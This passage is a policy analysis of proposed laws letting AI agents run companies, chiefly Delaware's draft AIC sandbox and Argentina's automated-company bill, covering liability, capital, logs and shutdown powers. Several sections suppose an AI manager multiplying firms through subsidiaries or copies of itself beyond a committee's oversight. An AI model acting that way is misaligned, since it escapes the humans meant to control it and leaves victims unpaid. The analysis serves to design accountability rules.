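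The Secretary of State would run the sandbox and chair a committee that decides on applications, normally within 30 days. The committee would have ten voting members, including the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, and decisions would require six votes. The governor would appoint four members and the Secretary of State two. Delaware's governor also appoints the Secretary of State, so the governor or the governor's appointee would choose seven of the ten voting members.

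The committee could exempt an AIC from state licensing rules and other regulations, but each agency could veto exemptions from the rules it enforces. AICs would still have to obey criminal and consumer-protection law, and Delaware cannot waive federal law. Applicants could not appeal a rejection by the committee.

### What the AI manager may do

The AI manager would run the business without routine human supervision. An AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking, but it would have to stay within a purpose it had filed with the state. Spotlight Delaware reports that when a reporter asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough", then said he did not believe a company would do that in practice. Federal nuclear licensing would be a real obstacle, but the draft does not list dangerous industries and relies on the committee to refuse them.

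Under the draft, an AIC may test its business only with a "counterparty", which is defined as an entity, and an individual does not count as an entity. Read literally, this rule would let an AIC sell chargers to shops but not to families, and would prevent it from running a gift shop like Andon Market. This may be a drafting accident, but it would keep consumers from dealing directly with AICs during the trial. They could still be hurt by an AIC's products, since a family might buy a charger from a shop without knowing that an AIC had imported it.

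The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, describes a rule under which a contract signed by the agent binds the company only if the agent's compliance system can prove that the agent had authority. The June draft contains no such rule. It makes the manager an agent of the AIC and leaves the rest mostly to ordinary law, under which a supplier can often rely on an agent that appears to have authority. The A-corp's signed tokens would make the agent's authority clearer because a supplier could check the agent's spending limit before accepting an order.

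The draft goes further than the A-corp on intent, which prosecutors may struggle to prove against a company without employees. Courts would presume that an AI agent intended whatever it did and any consequences a sensible human would have foreseen. They would also presume that the AIC knew every fact its agent held or could work out from its training. For example, if the agent had stored a report that a batch of chargers overheated, courts would presume that the AIC knew about the overheating.

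These presumptions would help most in civil cases. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a judge in a criminal trial may not tell the jury to presume that a defendant intended the ordinary consequences of their acts. Prosecutors might therefore still need evidence of the agent's intent. The presumption about knowledge could also be too broad, because a large model's training data covers almost every kind of product defect. A court would have to decide what the model "can derive" from that data about one particular charger.

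### Logs and warnings

The manager and the owner would each have to document every action in a signed record. The owner would also have to keep the AIC's business records for at least two years after the trial ends and show them to the Secretary of State on request. The draft's definition of a record covers everything the agent receives or produces, which could include its written reasoning.

Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to give its owner's name, contact details and registration number. It would also have to explain that the owner has protection from liability and that Delaware does not endorse the business, and say when the test will end and where to complain. Anyone who makes a deal with the AIC would have to bring disputes about it to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which has no juries. The company's name would have to contain "AIC" or the full phrase it stands for.

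These warnings would help a shop that buys 400 chargers, but no rule requires the shop to pass them on. The family whose kitchen burned would first have to learn the supplier's name from the shop. After that, the log would make the family's case much easier than one against an anonymous seller.

### Capital and insurance

An AIC would have to pass five tests of its finances at all times:

- It can continue in business.
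- It has enough capital for the kind of business it does.
- It can pay its debts when they fall due.
- Its assets exceed its debts plus a minimum amount.
- It holds at least that minimum in cash or something nearly as liquid.

The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. An AIC could buy insurance but would not have to, which is a weakness if the minimum is low.

The second test might compensate for a low minimum. In the *Walkovszky* taxi case, the companies carried only the insurance the law required, and the court left it to legislators to demand more. Under the Delaware draft, a judge could find that an AIC had met the official minimum but still had too little money for a business selling electrical goods. This flexibility helps victims, but owners could not be sure in advance how much money was enough, which might discourage honest applicants.

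An owner also has to add money if the company's capital falls below the minimum, and the AIC's creditors can enforce that duty. Suppose the minimum is $5,000, and Larkfield puts $10,000 into an AIC and keeps $10,000. A charger causes a fire, and the family wins $60,000. To pass the fourth test, the AIC needs assets of more than $65,000. It has $10,000, so Larkfield would owe it a little over $55,000, and the family could demand that money on the AIC's behalf. Larkfield has only $10,000, so the family would collect at most $20,000 from the two companies together.

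If judges read the duty this way, an AIC's owner would have hardly any limited liability, because it would have to cover every debt the AIC could not pay. But under another clause, the owner is not liable for the AIC's debts, even "by way of contribution", merely because it is the owner. The draft does not explain how the two clauses fit together. A court might limit the top-up duty to money the owner should have contributed before the fire. Legislators could settle the question in a sentence. It matters more than most of the draft's other details because it determines whether a wealthy owner can leave victims unpaid.

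### When the owner loses protection

The draft starts from the usual rule that a company's debts are its own. It then limits two arguments that victims commonly use to hold an owner liable: that the company was merely the owner's tool, and that it acted as the owner's agent. Neither argument could succeed on its own if the AIC had enough capital when it caused the harm. If the AIC had too little, the victim could use them but would still have to persuade a judge.

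Even with enough capital, the owner is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law. The draft's definition of "willful" covers an owner who should have known that the law prohibited the conduct. The owner is also liable if it allowed business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the filed purpose.

Whether this protects victims depends on the word "used". If Dana tells the AIC's agent to ignore safety rules, Larkfield has plainly used the AIC to break the law. If she gives no instructions and never reads the log, Larkfield could argue that it did not use the AIC to break the law. An owner owes a duty of care to the AIC, but only the owner can sue in the AIC's name to enforce the AIC's rights. Legislators could close this gap by making an owner liable if it fails to read warnings in the log.

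The owner may not take profits out if that would leave the AIC with too little capital. This would stop the agent from emptying the company each month, as many owners of ordinary small companies do. But an owner must repay an improper payout only if it knew the payout broke the rule, so an inattentive owner again does better than a careful one. The AIC must also cover many of the costs its owner incurs as its member, including in lawsuits, with money that might otherwise have gone to victims.

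### Suspension, dissolution and expiry

The Secretary of State could immediately suspend or expel an AIC, and order its dissolution, on reasonable grounds to believe that its owner was breaking the law or about to. The Secretary could also do so over conduct that harmed the state's interests or went beyond the approved test. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that officials can "ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve" an AIC, but the draft also lets the Secretary order dissolution without a court.

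This off-switch is fast and powerful but has few safeguards against mistakes. An owner can appeal only to the committee, which the Secretary chairs, and the draft allows no further appeal. Permanently dissolving a company on such limited evidence is hard to defend, and an owner would probably challenge it under the constitutional right to due process.

A creditor, the Attorney General or the Secretary could also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that lacked capital, acted unlawfully, strayed from its purpose or had no AI agent for 30 days. Letting creditors apply is valuable because a supplier may notice an AIC is in trouble long before a regulator does.

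Each test could last up to 24 months. The sandbox would start within six months of the law's enactment and run for 30 months, and the whole law would expire 36 months after enactment. These dates create a problem for late claims. Suppose a test runs from month 6 to month 30, and the AIC publishes a notice of dissolution in month 31. Some victims would have three years to sue, until month 67, but the AIC's records must be kept only until month 54, and the law that created the AIC would have expired in month 36. Other Delaware law might preserve the claims, but the draft should preserve them explicitly and require owners to keep the records for as long as victims can sue.

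### Whether an AIC could multiply

Under the Delaware General Assembly draft, an AIC could not form another AIC and own it, but the draft does not mention ordinary subsidiaries. An AIC would have the power to do anything "necessary or convenient" for its filed purpose, so it could probably own an LLC if that served the business, unless the committee forbade it. That LLC would be a Delaware entity and could apply to own a second AIC, which would put two AICs in the same ownership chain with an ordinary company between them.

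The draft also has no rules on copying the AI manager, including copies that the manager starts to help with its own work. An AIC's owner chooses its manager, and no clause prevents the owner of another AIC from choosing a copy of that manager. The operating agreement must summarize how the agent works and how its developers trained it, but that agreement is not part of the public certificate.

An owner can have several AICs, though each AIC can have only one owner. Each innovation needs its own application, and each approval allows one AIC, so during the trial the main limit on their number would be the committee's willingness to approve more. If Larkfield applied for ten AICs to sell ten brands of the same charger, the committee could refuse nine of them. But it might never hear about ten ordinary subsidiaries under a single approved AIC.

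That restraint could disappear if the trial went well. Patibanda-Sanchez has said that she wants "to exit the AIC Act out of the sandbox" and make it part of the state's ordinary law. Without a committee, the remaining obstacles would be capital and an annual tax of $1,000, or about $83 a month. In the earlier growth model, 100 firms each reinvested $300 a month in new firms that cost $1,000, while 10% of all firms failed every month, and their number grew to about 892 in a year. If each firm paid the tax first, it would reinvest about $217 a month, and the number would still grow to about 376. A serious capital requirement could slow growth much more. The lack of rules on subsidiaries and copies, a small problem in a supervised trial, would be a large one in a permanent law.

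### Supporters and critics in Delaware

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a legal form makes an AI agent visible to the law and gives the people it harms someone to sue. Patrick Callahan, who chaired the committee that studied the issue, similarly said that agents are already doing business with no clear party to hold accountable when things go wrong, according to Spotlight Delaware.

The AIC would improve on an ordinary LLC. Its customers would know they were dealing with an AI, regulators could read its log, and the public certificate would name its owner. A victim could also quickly find out where to serve legal papers. But Callahan overstates the present gap, because courts already hold businesses responsible for their software, as happened with Air Canada. The gap exists mainly when the business has no traceable owner or no money.

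It is also unclear from the supporters' argument why the owners who most need watching would apply. Zeberkiewicz says the attraction is the liability shield, which he compares to that of any LLC, but an owner can already get an LLC's shield without showing a committee anything. Exemptions from state rules may attract some businesses, and a clear legal status may help others win customers, but someone who wants many disposable companies would not apply. The draft does not require any existing AI-run company to become an AIC, so the trial would mostly provide evidence about businesses that are willing to be watched.

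Secrecy would make even that evidence less useful. Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that records applicants and owners submit to the regulators would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. Regulators could share them with other agencies, and a victim who sued could still seek the AIC's own records in court. But a shop deciding whether to trust an AIC could not find out from the state how many complaints the AIC had received. The committee must publish a final report, and legislators could require it to list complaints, suspensions and unpaid claims by company without revealing trade secrets.

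Norm Ai, which sells AI for legal and compliance work, is another concern. Nay, its chief executive, wrote the July article with Patibanda-Sanchez, and they describe the company as leading the public-private partnership that is developing the framework for industry to take part. The Innovation Attorney reports that the state drafted the bill alongside Norm Ai, after the company reached a valuation of $1.2 billion in June. That sequence is doubtful, since the draft is dated June 2. Norm Ai's role in the program is clear from Nay's article, but its influence on the bill's text is less certain. Either way, a company that hopes to sell services to AICs should not help decide how much supervision they need.

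Delaware has a financial interest too. Taxes and fees from companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit" to Delaware. LoPucki's warning about competition for charters applies here because the Secretary of State would promote the AIC, set its minimum capital, supervise it and collect its fees.

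On October 26, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer requesting documents on safety assessments and industry involvement. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), lawmakers fear that business owners could escape liability, and Comer warned his investigation could lead to federal limits on state AI programs. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the liability shield excessively generous and thought its supporters had not adequately justified it.

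That criticism is fair for an owner who pays little attention, since the exceptions for fraud and illegality mostly depend on what the owner did or should have known. It is less fair to the capital rules, which in some respects require more of an AIC's owner than ordinary law does of an LLC's. The way legislators resolve the conflict over the top-up duty might change the minds of both critics and supporters.

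Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. Quinn reports that as of November 19, nobody had introduced the draft proposal in the General Assembly. Spotlight Delaware expects a legislator to introduce it in 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, three-fifths of the members of each house will have to vote for it.

### Argentina's "non-human corporations"

President Javier Milei's proposal was more radical than Delaware's. Mentat's *The human-optional corporation* reports that he proposed a "non-human corporation" in a June 2026 Financial Times article. AI agents or robots would run it, and it would not need a human shareholder, owner or director. This is the kind of company that Hoel and Aguirre most want to prevent.

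*Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports that the government's bill would replace the 1972 company law, move paperwork online, and recognize both DAOs and *sociedades automatizadas* (automated companies). Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended the bill before a Senate committee in late June. Senators and others raised concerns about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. Perfil's *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* (2026) adds that the bill would reduce the state's role in how companies organize themselves. The bill would therefore introduce automated companies while loosening supervision of companies in general, whereas Delaware would supervise its AICs more closely than ordinary companies.

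Supporters hope the new company forms will bring investment. Diario Panorama's *La sociedad automatizada es lo que Argentina necesita* (2026) presents the bill as a way to make Argentina attractive to the digital economy. In La Nación, Fernando Tomeo's *Milei vs. Harari* (2026) replied that innovation should not become an excuse to weaken principles that have worked for decades. In Pessarini's *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (2026), experts who spoke to the news agency EFE were harsher, warning of a "laboratory of artificial impunity".

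Daniel Vítolo, who used to run the government's company registry, thinks the press has exaggerated. In Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026), he plays down the likely effect of non-human corporations and points out that AI still has no legal personality in Argentina. He favors granting it so that AI can be regulated.

The bill's safeguards support Vítolo's view more than the talk of impunity. The Next Web reported that an automated company would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. A promoter is normally the person who sets a company up. If Dana were the promoter of an automated company that sold the charger, the family could collect the whole $60,000 from her personal assets, including her house. She would be liable even if she had done nothing wrong and had given the company enough money.

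Unlimited liability also discourages creating more companies, because each one adds to the promoter's risk. If each has a 1% chance a year of causing a $60,000 fire, one company exposes Dana to an expected loss of $600 a year, and a thousand expose her to $600,000. She would be liable for every company's debts, even if she set up a separate company for each brand. But a wealthy owner could still pay someone without assets to be the promoter, unless the law also required the promoter to have assets, carry insurance or take a real share of the profits.

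The rule could also deter honest founders from registering their companies as automated. An entrepreneur who can form an ordinary company with limited liability, let an AI run it and sign the paperwork personally has little reason to accept unlimited liability. The new company type might then attract few companies and little investment, while AI-run businesses continued under the old ones. To prevent this, Argentina would have to apply the same liability to any company that AI agents manage, whatever its founder calls it.

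In August the government dropped the idea of automated companies without human participation. The revised plan requires a company run by AI to have a responsible person, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). This is much closer to Hoel and Aguirre's demand for an accountable human than to Milei's original article, but Hoel and Aguirre want that human to have real control. A representative who only receives legal papers, or a promoter who sets up the company and then leaves, might be responsible for an AI that neither can stop. In September, Pessarini still described the measure as a bill.

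### Human holding companies above AI-run firms

An academic proposal from 2026 would instead let AI run only operating companies, which deal with customers and suppliers, and have a human-controlled holding company own them. The AI would make the daily decisions, and the humans would keep an owner's powers.

Larkfield already looks somewhat like this, with one company on top and ten below. But an AI agent runs the top company too, so it decides how many subsidiaries to form and how much money each receives. If Dana had to make those decisions, the agent could not open an eleventh charger company the day after the fire. She could also replace the agent in all ten subsidiaries at once, which would help if they all ran copies of one model with the same fault.

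The arrangement suits business practice, because large firms already own their operations through subsidiaries and their directors do not approve every purchase. It also means no human has to supervise thousands of small decisions. Dana would have to approve perhaps a dozen large ones a year, which she could do carefully.

Human control at the top would not by itself ensure that anyone paid for the kitchen, so a law would need to combine the two-tier structure with group liability or compulsory insurance. It would also have to stop the subsidiaries from forming companies of their own, or the agent could keep creating companies one level further down. And the human directors could become nominees who approve whatever the AI recommends. Still, officials could check a holding company more easily than a thousand operating companies, because they would only need to test whether a few people understood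 and could reverse a few decisions.

Delaware could adopt much of this by amending its draft, which already requires an AIC's owner to be a Delaware entity during the trial. Legislators would have to add that humans must control that entity, and that only the entity may form new companies for the group.

### The four approaches compared

An outright ban would forbid companies that AI agents run without a human in control. It would be the simplest rule for victims and regulators, and officials would not have to judge whether a particular firm had enough capital. But its success would depend on distinguishing people who really control a company from those who only sign its documents, which is also a problem for the responsible-human rules. The two bills and the A-corp would openly allow AI management, making the companies that register easier to monitor. They would still need to give other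 companies strong reasons to register.

| | Delaware's AIC draft | Argentina's bill | A-corp | Outright bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | The AIC and its one owner, which must be a Delaware entity during the trial | The company, its human representative and its promoter | The A-corp, with identified human owners on record | The human in control, or whoever set up an illegal firm |
| Who pays? | The AIC first; the owner for missing capital, fraud and some other misconduct | The company and the promoter, without limit | The A-corp; owners only in cases such as fraud or too little capital | The company under ordinary law, and any human personally at fault |
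| Who can stop the firm? | Its owner, the Secretary of State and the Court of Chancery | Courts, and the responsible human if the law gives that person real control | Its owners and the courts; loss of valid credentials would cut it off from trade | The human in control, and authorities if there is none |
| May it multiply? | One approval per AIC, and no AIC may own another; silent on ordinary subsidiaries and copied managers | No specific limit reported, but each firm adds to its promoter's risk | Yes, but each new A-corp needs registration, money and a human owner | Not lawfully, though owners could hide behind frontmen |
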